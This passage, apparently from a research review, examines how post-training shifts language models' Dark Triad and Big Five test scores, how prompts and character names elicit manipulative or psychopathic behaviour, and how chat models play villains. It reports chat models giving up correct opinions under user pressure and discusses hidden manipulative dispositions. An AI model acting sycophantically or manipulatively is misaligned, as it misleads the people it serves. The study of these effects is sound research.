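The starting scores deserve more suspicion. A model that chose its TRAIT answers at random would score 50. Llama 2's scores of 56.6, 47.8 and 46.3 on the dark traits are close to that, as is its 51.8 for agreeableness. Some of the fall may therefore come from a model learning to tell the answers apart, with no dark disposition to suppress in the first place. (Its scores for conscientiousness and openness are well above 50, so it wasn't guessing on every question.)

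The small effect of preference tuning is also ambiguous, because it was the second stage of training. Scores on the dark traits were already between 6.8 and 12.4 by then, so they had little room to fall. To measure the effect of preference tuning alone, a researcher would have to apply it directly to the base model.

Lee and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. They trained a classifier on TRAIT to label which trait a text shows and whether its level is high or low. For each trait, they then subtracted the share of low examples from the share of high ones. In Tulu2Mix, the sign of this difference matched the direction of the model's change for seven of the eight traits. In UltraFeedback, the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed in personality, which would explain why training on them changed the model so little. This result covers only one preference dataset,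 and pairs that differ in personality can have a larger effect. Li and colleagues, for instance, lowered Llama 2 Chat's scores on dark traits by preference tuning on questionnaire answers.

The match in direction between the training data and the score changes doesn't extend to size. Tulu2Mix leans far more heavily towards low openness (−31.1 on the classifier's measure) than towards low Machiavellianism (−0.01), yet openness fell by 8 points and Machiavellianism by 35. Narcissism fell by 38 points although the data leaned slightly towards high narcissism. The model does not seem to have learned each trait separately from examples of that trait. The results fit better with the persona selection view, in which every polite and competent reply is evidence about who is speaking. On that view, examples that never mention manipulation could still make a manipulative speaker less likely.

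Results from one model family can show that supervised fine-tuning alone is enough to produce low scores on dark traits, but not that other base models start with scores as high or that other training data would have the same effect.

### Other open models

The appendix to the TRAIT paper has scores for four more base models and their descendants. The table shows these scores averaged over the three templates. The Dark Triad column also averages over the three dark traits.

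| Base model | Chat model | Dark Triad | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Tulu 2 SFT | 44.3 → 12.5 | 53.2 → 76.0 | 33.9 → 20.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Tulu 2 DPO | 44.3 → 10.7 | 53.2 → 75.4 | 33.9 → 22.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 Chat | 44.3 → 23.6 | 53.2 → 76.2 | 33.9 → 38.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral SFT | 18.0 → 9.9 | 73.8 → 73.7 | 18.2 → 23.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr (SFT, then DPO) | 18.0 → 13.3 | 73.8 → 67.2 | 18.2 → 40.0 |
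| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 Instruct | 18.4 → 13.6 | 71.5 → 76.6 | 21.7 → 35.8 |
| OLMo 7B | OLMo Instruct | 54.8 → 29.0 | 55.7 → 66.7 | 40.2 → 33.2 |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma Instruct | 40.6 → 24.5 | 58.5 → 70.5 | 29.2 → 32.3 |

The Dark Triad average falls in every row. Default suppression is between 0.16 and 0.34 for Llama 2, OLMo and Gemma, whose base models score fairly close to 50, but only between 0.05 and 0.08 for Mistral and Llama 3. Those last two base models already recommend the decent option most of the time, which makes sense because the test asks for advice, and most written advice doesn't tell the reader to exploit people.

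A drop of 0.05 is also sensitive to the choice of template. Llama 3's psychopathy score rose after post-training under one template, from 6.3 to 8.6, and OLMo's rose from 60.1 to 74.0 under another. If newer base models resemble Llama 3 more than Llama 2, TRAIT will show little default suppression in them. Post-training could still have changed them, because the test measures only which of four answers the model prefers.

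Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2 share a base model, but Llama 2 Chat, which Meta tuned with human feedback partly for safety, has about twice Tulu 2's Dark Triad score and a much higher neuroticism score. So training aimed at safety is neither necessary for low Dark Triad scores nor enough to guarantee the lowest ones.

### Base and chat models on the Big Five

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their chat versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. It answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

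They then turned the usual question round and tried to predict from a set of trait scores whether it came from a base model or a chat model. Their method, logistic regression, fits the equation

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + β₁z₁ + … + β₆z₆

where P is the probability that the scores belong to a chat model and each z is a trait score in standard deviations. A trait with a positive β points towards a chat model.

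| Trait | β | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | 0.74 to 2.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 0.03 to 1.44 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | p = 0.739 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | p = 0.089 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | −2.00 to −0.41 |

These logistic coefficients measure changes in odds, not differences in trait scores, although the paper describes the first as chat models scoring about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness. With the other traits held fixed, one extra standard deviation of agreeableness multiplies the odds that the respondent is a chat model by e^0.74, or about 2.1. If the odds were even before, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.68. For neuroticism, the factor is e^−1.20, or about 0.30. The coefficients therefore show which traits distinguish chat models from base models, but not how much any trait is suppressed by default.

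The interval for agreeableness, the trait people most associate with chat models, barely excludes zero, so the evidence for a difference is weak. Repeated answers add little, because 27 answers from one model are still evidence about only that model, and there are only six pairs of base and chat models.

Scores also varied less after post-training, for every trait except agreeableness. Han and colleagues report the fall in variability as 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation in one place and as 60–66% in another, so its size is uncertain. One would expect a fall if post-training replaces many possible speakers with one assistant. This matters for suppression because an undesirable trait can become rarer either when the average score shifts or when extreme answers disappear and the average stays the same.

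Han and colleagues also found that self-regulation became more closely tied to the Big Five. Only conscientiousness and agreeableness predicted it in the base models, while all five traits did in the chat models, with higher neuroticism predicting lower self-regulation. They take this as a sign of a more consolidated personality. A simpler possibility is that the chat models had learned which answers sound good on any questionnaire. Zierahn and colleagues' finding that four of the five traits merged into one gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

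Their study is also the broadest check on the direction of the change. They compared base models directly with instruction-tuned variants and found a shift towards socially desirable traits. They doubt that the questionnaires measure the same thing in a model as in a person, so they don't conclude that post-training gives a model a better personality. The result is evidence that post-training changes how models answer these questionnaires, but it doesn't extend to the Dark Triad, which they did not test.

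### One pair of models, tested on behaviour

All of these comparisons rely on models' descriptions of themselves or their recommendations to others. In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) instead scored behaviour on four scales he designed for language models. The ten models he tested include one matched pair, the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Scale | What it measures | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
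| Reactivity | how much answers change when irrelevant context changes | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Compliance | how often the model gives up its opinion under pressure | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Sociality | how much the model attends to the relationship without being told to | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Resilience | how well performance holds up under stress | 0.54 | 0.95 |

None of these is a dark trait, but two are related to undesirable traits. Compliance, which is close to sycophancy, was tested over five turns in which a simulated user disagreed politely, insisted, appealed to authority, applied emotional pressure and finally questioned the model's competence. The chat model gave in on half of the questions and the base model on none. Sociality, the closest of these traits to warmth, hardly changed.

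Both results could be artefacts. A base model that isn't holding a conversation may never appear to change its mind, and this one handled complicated requests so badly that it scored 0.17 on that kind of stress, compared with 0.94 for the chat model. Jeong's scripts also score answers largely by counting keywords and applying fixed rules, which could miss warmth expressed in unexpected ways. He treats the sociality result as only suggestive because it rests on one pair of models. It is still worth repeating on other models, because a chat model that describes itself as kinder but is no more attentive to the user would fit the third reading of a low score, in which only the self-description has changed.

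### Models without a public base version

Outsiders can't make these comparisons for most commercial models, because the companies offer only the chat versions. For GPT-4 or Claude, a researcher can measure T(chat, p0) but not T(base, p0), and so can't calculate default suppression. GPT-3 was an exception because its base version was also available.

One substitute is to compare commercial chat models with open base models. Lee and colleagues compared a group of aligned models that included GPT-4 and Claude with a group of base models from other developers. The average Dark Triad score was 9.3 for the aligned models and 27.0 for the base models. But the groups differ in size, pretraining data and general ability as well as in post-training, and any of these could lower the score.

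Suppression in a single model is very uncertain when its base model's score is unknown. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.0 on psychopathy under all three templates, while the open base models averaged between 11.9 (Mistral) and 60.1 (OLMo). Default suppression would be about 0.12 if Claude's base model resembled Mistral and 0.60 if it resembled OLMo. A more capable base model might have scored lower than either, leaving post-training almost nothing to remove.

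Comparing successive releases, as Li and colleagues did, has the same weakness, since a new release may change everything at once. Developers could settle the matter by publishing scores for their own base models, and Marks and colleagues have shown that Anthropic's researchers can run tests on the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Until developers publish those scores, open models are the best guide to how post-training affects commercial models, though only a rough one. The elicited rise is easier to study because measuring it requires only the chat model.

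### Which traits fall, and at which stage

The evidence for a reliable drop is strongest for psychopathy. Psychopathy scores are lower after post-training on both the Short Dark Triad and TRAIT, in every model family when averaged over templates, although the drop is small where the base model already scored low. Machiavellianism and narcissism also fall in every family on TRAIT. They rose on the Short Dark Triad, but that result deserves less weight because it depends on mild items and on GPT-3's near-random answers. The evidence that all three traits fall therefore comes mostly from one test and from small, older models.

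Agreeableness usually rises, though not in the Mistral family, where it stayed level after supervised fine-tuning and fell after preference tuning.

Whether chat models score lower on neuroticism than their base models depends on the test. They score lower on the self-report questionnaire in the study by Han and colleagues, but on TRAIT neuroticism rises in Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma. The results for openness also conflict. It is the trait most strongly associated with chat models on the questionnaire, but on TRAIT it fell from 74.9 to 57.7 in Llama 3. Both studies included Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B among their base models, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the conflict. A chat model's questionnaire answers may describe it as calm and curious even when it recommends the worried or conventional course of action. TRAIT might also count ordinary caution as neurotic, though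 that is a guess.

Extraversion scores on TRAIT fall after post-training in all five model families, though few people would call extraversion undesirable. Post-training makes the assistant quieter as well as kinder, which complicates the idea that it targets bad traits.

Evidence from only two sequences of models suggests that supervised fine-tuning is the stage that lowers scores on undesirable traits. In the Llama 2 sequence, nearly all of the reduction occurred at that stage. In the Mistral sequence, supervised fine-tuning cut the Dark Triad average from 18.0 to 9.9, but preference tuning then raised it to 13.3 and raised neuroticism from 23.1 to 40.0. Preference tuning can therefore increase undesirable traits, as the rise in sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 also suggests. The effects of the two stages are hard to separate, however, because developers often take the example answers for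 supervised fine-tuning from an existing chat model, and a model trained on those answers may inherit the effects of the earlier model's preference tuning.

Neither sequence includes a separate stage of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which is now a standard part of post-training. The Olmo 3 models would allow a cleaner test, since their developers have published the model from every stage. A researcher could give each of these models the same scenarios, and also apply preference tuning directly to the base model, before supervised fine-tuning brings the dark scores close to zero.

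## What happens when a chat model is told to adopt an undesirable trait?

Prompting a chat model to be callous or manipulative usually raises its score for that trait, by an amount that depends on the trait, the wording and the model. Geng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of wordings. They collected examples of hundreds of traits from the small chat model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Naming a trait and naming a character

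Each scale runs between two opposite descriptions, called poles, such as joyful and miserable or cowardly and brave. For each scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten scenarios in which people at the two poles would act differently. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether the scenarios were suitable, which left 402 usable scales.

Qwen then answered the scenarios under three kinds of prompt. A trait instruction contained only the name of the pole. A character prompt contained only the name of a fictional character whom volunteers had rated near that pole, such as Petyr Baelish. A combined prompt included both the character and the trait, for example describing Baelish as "known for being cunning". Qwen wrote 150 responses for each pole under each kind of prompt.

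GPT-4.1-mini also acted as the judge, placing every response between 0 (strongly one pole) and 100 (strongly the other). The score s is the average of the whole numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

s = Σ k × P(k)

If the judge gave a probability of 0.5 to 80, 0.3 to 70 and 0.2 to 50, the score would be 40 + 21 + 10 = 71. A response that scored 70 or above counted as a strong example of the upper pole, and one that scored 30 or below counted as a strong example of the lower pole. The researchers kept a scale only if each pole had at least ten strong examples.

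The scenario check flagged one pole as ethically worse than the other on 54 of the scales. The last column shows how often the worse pole fell short of ten.

| Prompt | Scales kept, out of 402 | Harmful poles below the floor, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Trait instruction | 255 (63%) | 18 (33%) |
| Character only | 310 (77%) | 5 (9%) |
| Character and trait | 385 (96%) | 0 |

On a third of these scales, the trait instruction produced the harmful trait strongly in fewer than ten of 150 responses, or under 7%. The 36 harmful poles that passed needed only ten strong responses, so the instruction did not necessarily produce those traits easily. For the same reason, the zero in the last row does not show how well chat models play villains.

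### Was alignment training the cause?

Geng and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes the model decline to act out the harmful pole of a trait even when prompted to. That may be right, but trait instructions also failed on many scales with no harmful pole. The instructions failed on 147 of the 402 scales (37%), and at most 54 of those 147 could have been morally loaded.

The published counts allow a rough comparison of harmful and ordinary poles. If all 54 loaded scales failed, then 93 of the other 348 did too, or 27%. If the only loaded scales to fail were the 18 whose harmful pole failed, then 129 of the others failed, or 37%. A scale fails when either of its poles does, so the failure rate for a single ordinary pole could be as low as 13% (half of 27%) or as high as 37%. The rate for harmful poles was 33%, so they may have failed two and a half times as often as ordinary poles,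 or no more often.

The paper doesn't give the failure rate for the harmless poles of the same 54 scales, which would be the best comparison. If Qwen readily acted kind but not cruel in the same ten scenarios, the scenarios and the bare wording of the prompt probably wouldn't explain the failure.

Adding a character also helped with harmless traits. Trait instructions lost at least 93 ordinary scales and the combined prompt lost at most 17, so the combined prompt recovered at least 76 scales with no obvious ethical reason for suppression. A character's history and manner of speaking give a small model more to act on than a lone adjective does. Some of the scales are also obscure (one runs from Coke to Pepsi).

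Trait instructions seem to have worked less well than the combined prompt, even on scales where they met the minimum threshold. On the 220 scales that met it under all three prompts, the relations between traits inside the model correlated with human ratings at 0.635 for trait instructions and 0.775 for the combined prompt.

The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Four people checked 100 of its scores, all for responses to the combined prompt. Of the responses the judge had accepted as strong examples, they agreed with it on 79%, found 15% unclear and thought 6% showed the opposite pole. Nobody checked its accuracy on responses to trait instructions, where the model may have expressed the trait more subtly. The researchers also didn't count refusals, so a shortfall could consist of refusals, kind answers or bland ones.

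To attribute the shortfall to post-training, a researcher would also need the base version of Qwen, which Geng and colleagues did not test. Let F be the share of poles that fall below the floor. The part of the shortfall that post-training adds specifically to harmful traits is then

[F(chat, harmful) − F(chat, harmless)] − [F(base, harmful) − F(base, harmless)]

If the chat model's rates were 0.33 and 0.15 and the base model's were 0.20 and 0.16 (all invented except the 0.33), the differences would be 0.18 and 0.04. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.14, less than half of the original 0.33. The base model would need a prompt it can follow, such as the third-person character sketch that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used.

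### Prompted scores on TRAIT

Lee and colleagues tested trait instructions on four chat models with TRAIT, their set of multiple-choice scenarios. Each prompt assigned the model a high or low level of a trait and defined the trait. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over three prompt templates, before and after the instruction.

| Model | Psychopathy, told high | Machiavellianism, told high | Narcissism, told high | Conscientiousness, told low |
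|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.3 → 72.3 | 11.0 → 98.8 | 7.5 → 99.4 | 92.6 → 6.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.7 → 98.9 | 22.0 → 97.4 | 15.5 → 95.6 | 92.6 → 31.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.9 → 76.2 | 15.6 → 76.4 | 12.7 → 72.4 | 87.8 → 33.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 21.4 → 72.2 | 29.9 → 77.1 | 19.4 → 74.6 | 81.6 → 46.9 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the elicited rise in psychopathy ranges from 0.51 for Llama 2 Chat to 0.89 for GPT-3.5. These scores are too high to support the claim in the paper's introduction that prompting cannot elicit a high level of psychopathy. The abstract names low conscientiousness as another trait that prompts have trouble producing.

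The models resisted psychopathy somewhat more than the other dark traits. After the instruction, they averaged 79.8 for psychopathy, compared with 87.3 for Machiavellianism and 85.4 for narcissism. Lee and colleagues suggest that psychopathy is the dark trait closest to the harms that alignment training is meant to prevent. But GPT-4 accounts for nearly all of the gap. If it had scored 99 on psychopathy, close to its scores on the other two traits, the average would have been about 86.5.

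GPT-4's resistance depended on the template. Its psychopathy score after the instruction was 37.3 under one template, 80.0 under another and 99.7 under the third. If post-training caused the low score, a change of wording could almost completely undo that effect.

How morally bad a trait is was also a poor predictor of whether the instruction to adopt it failed. The models adopted low agreeableness fairly easily, averaging about 13 on agreeableness after the instruction, even though it is an undesirable trait. Carelessness is a milder fault than cruelty, but it was harder to elicit, and conscientiousness still averaged about 30. High neuroticism was also difficult to elicit, with a score of 72.3. Some instructions failed even though the requested trait was not undesirable. Under the third template, GPT-3.5 scored 59.2 on neuroticism by default and 59.7 after an instruction to be low in it,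 though a developer would have little apparent reason to train an assistant to resist being calm.

A comparison of two sizes of Llama 2 Chat gives better evidence of a restraint specific to undesirable traits. The 13-billion-parameter model followed instructions better than the 7-billion one for 13 of the 16 combinations of trait and level. It did worse on high psychopathy, where the score fell from 72.0 to 61.7, on low agreeableness and, slightly, on high neuroticism. The first two are antisocial, and a general lack of ability can't explain why the larger model did worse on them while improving on most of the others. However, the larger model adopted Machiavellianism and narcissism more readily, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

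TRAIT may overstate how far a model would go in its own writing, because the model cannot refuse and only has to choose from answers that are already written, including callous ones. Geng and colleagues required Qwen to write the behaviour itself, which may partly explain why trait instructions looked less effective in their experiment. Telling a model to fake a bad profile on a questionnaire is a different request, because it specifies particular answers instead of a character.

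### Do the models know what the traits look like?

A model might fail to act careless because it doesn't know which behaviour is careless. Lee and colleagues' classification experiment makes that unlikely for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave both models statements from the IPIP-NEO questionnaire and asked which Big Five trait each statement concerned and whether it described a high or low level of that trait. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 120-item and 300-item versions, with no worked examples in the prompt.

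| Classifier | Level, 120 items | Level, 300 items | Trait, 120 items | Trait, 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 97.7 | 55.0 | 49.7 |

Both models almost always recognised the trait's level. They were much worse at naming the trait, although a statement about losing one's temper, for example, can reasonably suggest either low agreeableness or high neuroticism. An inability to tell careful from careless behaviour therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's incomplete shift to low conscientiousness.

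The experiment did not include Dark Triad statements or the Mistral and Llama models. The evidence on psychopathy is more direct for GPT-4, which helped write the TRAIT answers, including the psychopathic ones, and chose the psychopathic answers 99.7% of the time under one template. Qwen similarly produced enough strong examples of every harmful pole once the prompt also named a character.

### Asking for a trait by degrees

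Serapio-García and colleagues developed a way to prompt a model for a particular level of a trait, whereas most trait instructions specify only the trait or its opposite. They started with 70 pairs of opposite adjectives that earlier research had linked to the Big Five, and a psychometrician filled gaps in the list, bringing it to 104. The prompt combines these adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to give nine levels of each trait. For low agreeableness, for example, the model receives a self-description with words such as "unaltruistic" and "uncooperative" and is told to respond in a way that matches it.

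They tested 12 chat models on the 300-item IPIP-NEO, combining each of the 45 settings (five traits at nine levels) with 50 short biographies. To measure success, they used Spearman's rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score. For nine levels without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (9 × 80)

where d is the difference between a level's requested rank and the rank of its score. If the scores came out in the right order except that two neighbouring levels changed places, Σd² would be 2 and ρ would be 0.98. Eleven of the 12 models had an average ρ of at least 0.80.

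A high ρ means a model's scores rise with the prompted levels, but not that they reach the extremes. A model whose agreeableness rose evenly from 2.8 to 3.2 across the nine levels would have a perfect correlation of 1, as would one that rose evenly from 1 to 5. A restraint that kept the model from becoming very disagreeable could therefore go unnoticed. Serapio-García and colleagues also measured the distance between the median scores at the lowest and highest levels, which can be at most 4 points. Only the larger models clearly separated the two extremes.

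The method can also show whether an instruction changes only the trait it targets. When the researchers varied the four traits other than openness in Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a Google model, its median openness score stayed near 3. Conscientiousness and neuroticism changed more than openness did when the prompt targeted other traits, but less than when it targeted them directly.

These results show that fine adjustments to a prompt change models' Big Five self-reports, including at the undesirable ends of the scales. They don't show whether models would take on cruelty or manipulativeness by degrees, because the researchers did not apply the method to the Dark Triad. The researchers also left out base models, whose questionnaire answers were too unreliable.

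### Personas that name no trait

A prompt can change dark-trait scores without mentioning a dark trait. Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026) gave the Short Dark Triad to 12 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, in *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Each model answered as 17 personas: a "human", three personas defined by gender, six by age and seven by religious background. Repeating each of the 27 items 100 times per persona made 45,900 planned answers per model.

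The persona's gender barely changed the scores, and its age changed them slightly. Religious personas lowered the scores the most, and did so most consistently. Kratzke and colleagues think these descriptions evoke social norms associated with religion, such as self-restraint. They also warn that a persona can include attributes beyond the one it is labelled with. For example, their 54-year-old is also a "senior expert", which could raise narcissism for reasons unrelated to age.

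None of the personas told a model to be manipulative, vain or callous, so the study doesn't test whether these newer models obey such instructions, but it does provide a comparison for character prompts. If an ordinary identity can shift a dark-trait score, some of the change that a villain's name produces may come from answering as a person instead of as an assistant. Under the plain "human" persona and without reasoning, the models averaged 2.26 out of 5 on psychopathy, close to the 2.16 of the human comparison samples. They scored lower than people on Machiavellianism (2.81 against 3.20) and higher on narcissism (3.13 against 2.83).

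Kratzke and colleagues discarded refusals and badly formatted answers. For Phi-3.5 Mini without reasoning, this left 14,180 answers, less than a third of the number planned, so its scores may depend heavily on which questions produced usable answers.

### Shallow suppression or good acting?

GPT-4's Machiavellianism score rises from 0.11 to 0.99 when the model is prompted to adopt the trait. One interpretation is that the suppression is shallow, because a sentence is enough to undo it. The opposing interpretation is that GPT-4 is following an instruction to play a role.

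A chat model that scores high on an undesirable trait when told to adopt it may have the trait in suppressed form, or may only be following the instruction. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because a manipulative letter written on request can do its recipient the same harm either way. It matters more for behaviour that nobody requests. If the trait is suppressed, something other than an instruction, such as a long argument or a conflict of goals, might also bring it out. A high score under instruction gives little reason to expect this if the model is only obeying.

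Differences in compliance between models give some support to the acting view. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 scored 95.2 and Llama 2 Chat scored 73.3, averaged over all eight traits and both levels, where 100 is full compliance. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms that help models follow instructions and understand language also help them imitate human traits. Post-training strengthens instruction-following, so it could both lower a bad trait's default score and make the score rise further when the model is told to adopt the trait. Compliance is also part of agreeableness, so a model that acts nasty when asked may be showing the disposition its developers wanted.

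If a model were only following instructions, it would adopt bad traits as readily as good ones of similar difficulty. The larger Llama 2 Chat's resistance to psychopathy is a possible counterexample, and so are Qwen's failures to adopt harmful poles, if it failed less often on harmless ones. Such resistance would be evidence that post-training restrains how the model responds to certain requests, but not that the trait is gone, because a model could still have a trait it declines to display.

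Several experiments could help separate the two views, the simplest being to give equivalent trait prompts to base and chat models. If a base model is harder to make manipulative than its chat version, the chat model's high score probably comes more from its training to follow instructions than from a disposition left over from pretraining.

Graded prompts would be another test. If a model is simply following instructions, a prompt to be "a bit" manipulative should make it slightly manipulative. If it becomes much more manipulative than that, while a prompt to be "a bit" talkative makes it only slightly more talkative, this would suggest that the first prompt released behavior it did not specify. The adjectives and qualifiers used by Serapio-García and colleagues would suit this experiment, with new words added for the dark traits.

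A researcher could also leave out the instruction and give the model a task that manipulation would help it complete. The acting view predicts little manipulation in this case, even from a model that performs the trait well on request, so manipulation without the instruction would be hard to explain as acting.

Finally, the researcher could cancel the instruction to be manipulative partway through a conversation and give the model an unrelated task. A model that was only playing a role should stop being manipulative, though the trait might persist somewhat because the model's earlier answers remain in the conversation. The experiment would therefore need a second group of conversations in which the model is told to adopt a harmless trait, such as talkativeness, at a similar strength. If manipulativeness lasted longer than talkativeness after the same cancellation, that would be evidence of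 a hidden disposition.

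## How well do chat models play villains?

To play a convincing villain, a model must not only be cruel when instructed but also keep up the character's motives, plan and way of speaking for a whole scene. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, compared how well chat models play heroes and villains, and found that the portrayals got worse as the characters got less moral. They attribute this to safety training, the part of post-training that discourages harmful output. If they are right, post-training suppresses undesirable traits even in text that is clearly fiction, where nobody would mistake the villain's views for the assistant's.

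### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

The Moral RolePlay test takes its scenes from CoSER, a collection of scenes and characters from novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how much background each scene supplied, and the researchers dropped scenes that scored below 3 out of 5. Gemini also gave every character some traits from a list of 77 (such as "Brave", "Ambitious" and "Deceitful") and one of four moral levels. Egoists, at level 3, put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Villains, at level 4, set out to hurt people or cause chaos.

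Few of the 54,591 character portrayals in the full dataset are of villains, so the researchers drew 200 characters from each level for the test, taken from 325 scenes. The moral paragons include Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables*, and the villains include Joffrey Baratheon of *Game of Thrones*.

The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor, then gives it the character's profile and the scene. Other language models rate the result. They list every moment that is out of character and give each a severity from 1 to 5. The fidelity score is

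S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the largest of them and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with two flaws, of severity 3 and 2, in six turns would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

### How much worse the villains are

Yi and colleagues tested models that ranked highly on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and GLM-4.6. The table shows the average over all models.

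| Level | Characters | Share of the full dataset | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Fidelity scores fall by 0.59 from paragons to villains, and 0.43 of that drop comes at the step to self-serving characters. One extra point of severity lowers the score by 0.5 or 0.6, so the whole gap equals about one more flaw of the mildest kind per character. Four fewer turns of dialogue would also lower the score by 0.6. The researchers don't report how many turns characters speak at each level, so part of the gap could come from villains speaking fewer turns.

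The wording of the prompt hardly mattered. Villains scored 2.61 when the model was told that it was the character and 2.60 when it was told to play the role. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer didn't help overall. Across seven models that can work with or without it, the villain score was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it. DeepSeek v3.1 improved from 2.71 to 2.82 with reasoning, but GLM-4.5 dropped from 2.69 to 2.55.

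A model's Arena rank did not predict how well it played villains. GLM-4.6 played villains best, with a score of 2.96, but was only tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place on Arena and came 14th of 18 as a villain. The rank correlation between the two sets of published scores is about −0.02. Yi and colleagues conclude that playing villains is a separate skill from helpful conversation. But they don't compare Arena rank with scores for playing heroes, and it may predict those just as badly.

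### Which traits cost the most

The average penalty was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the negative traits with the highest average penalties were "Hypocritical" (3.55), "Deceitful" (3.54) and "Selfish" (3.52), with "Manipulative" at 3.39. Yi and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, since these traits conflict most with training a model to be honest and helpful.

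Other numbers in the same analysis fit it less well. "Loyal" villains had a penalty of 3.74, higher than that of deceitful ones, and even loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43. The penalty for "Cruel" villains was only 3.33. Penalties also varied far more between individual villains than between traits, from 0.28 for Monsieur Bamatabois, another character in *Les Misérables*, to 3.88 for John Beecham of *The Alienist*, and both have the label "Cruel". Four of the five hardest villains have the label "Manipulative", but so do three of the five easiest. A list of traits doesn't capture much of what makes a villain hard to play.

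### A villain who shouts

Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning, failed to portray Maeve, a fairy queen who gets her way by charm and deception, and Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original story, she tries to seduce him to get into his tower, and he turns her down. Claude wrote the scene as a shouting match in which Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he shoved her and threatened to send her back "in pieces". She also revealed the location of a key in return for almost nothing, which a manipulator would have held back. The rater deducted a total of 16 points for the two characters. GLM-4.6 lost 8 points on the same scene, which it wrote as a battle of wits with "calculated smiles and subtle provocations".

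Claude played villains poorly, but not by making them too nice. If safety training had simply made the model kinder, it would probably have refused the role or softened Maeve. Instead, she was more openly hostile than she should have been. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than plain aggression. That is possible, but manipulation is also harder to write than anger. A manipulative line has to mislead the other character while showing the reader what the speaker wants, and a model that writes both characters must write one as if unaware of the other's plan.

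### Is safety training the cause?

The rarity of villains in the source novels can't explain the largest drop in role-playing quality. Models may have had fewer examples of villains in pretraining, but they play egoists almost as badly, and egoists are more common in the novels than paragons.

The small step from egoists to villains is awkward for the safety explanation too. Training against harm ought to weigh more on a character who sets out to hurt people than on one who is merely selfish, yet that step costs only 0.09. (A defender could answer that many egoists are manipulative, so training against deception would affect both groups.)

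The paper bases its claim that strongly safety-trained models have the most trouble playing villains on Claude's low places in the villain ranking. A fairer measure is how far each model's score falls from paragons to villains. In the comparison of seven models with and without reasoning, the two Claude models' scores fell by an average of 0.72 and the other five models' by 0.62. Grok 4 Fast's score fell as much as Claude's, by 0.72 without reasoning and 0.75 with it. The evidence for the claim is weak because the paper has no separate measure of how much safety training each model received.

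The raters are also language models that have been through post-training, so they might score a portrayal lower because the villain is nasty. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models score role-play much less reliably than other tasks. Yi and colleagues report no check of their raters against human judgement.

The most serious gap in Yi and colleagues' study is that they tested no base models, so villains may have been just as hard to play before post-training. This test would suit base models better than a questionnaire would, because a character profile and a scene already look like the opening of a script. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper (2026), they also note that the scenes are all literary, that the experiments are mostly in English, and that different prompts might reduce the problem.

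### Villains at successive training stages

Jun, Choi and colleagues came closer to a controlled test in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026). They wrote detailed profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and had five open chat models play them. In the main test, three characters talk for 18 turns and GPT-4o judges the scene. Scenes with mostly immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower in all five models. Whether the characters were famous or newly invented made little difference, so a lack of knowledge about particular villains doesn't explain the gap.

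Jun and colleagues then changed only the motivations in each profile. Giving moral characters immoral motives lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 12.2 points, while giving immoral characters moral motives raised it by 2.4. The changes probably differ in size because either edit makes the profile contradict itself. If the contradiction lowers the score equally in both cases, the change of motive accounts for (12.2 + 2.4)/2 = 7.3 points and the contradiction for 4.9. The effect of motive is then close to the 8.4-point gap between this model's scores on the original moral and immoral scenes.

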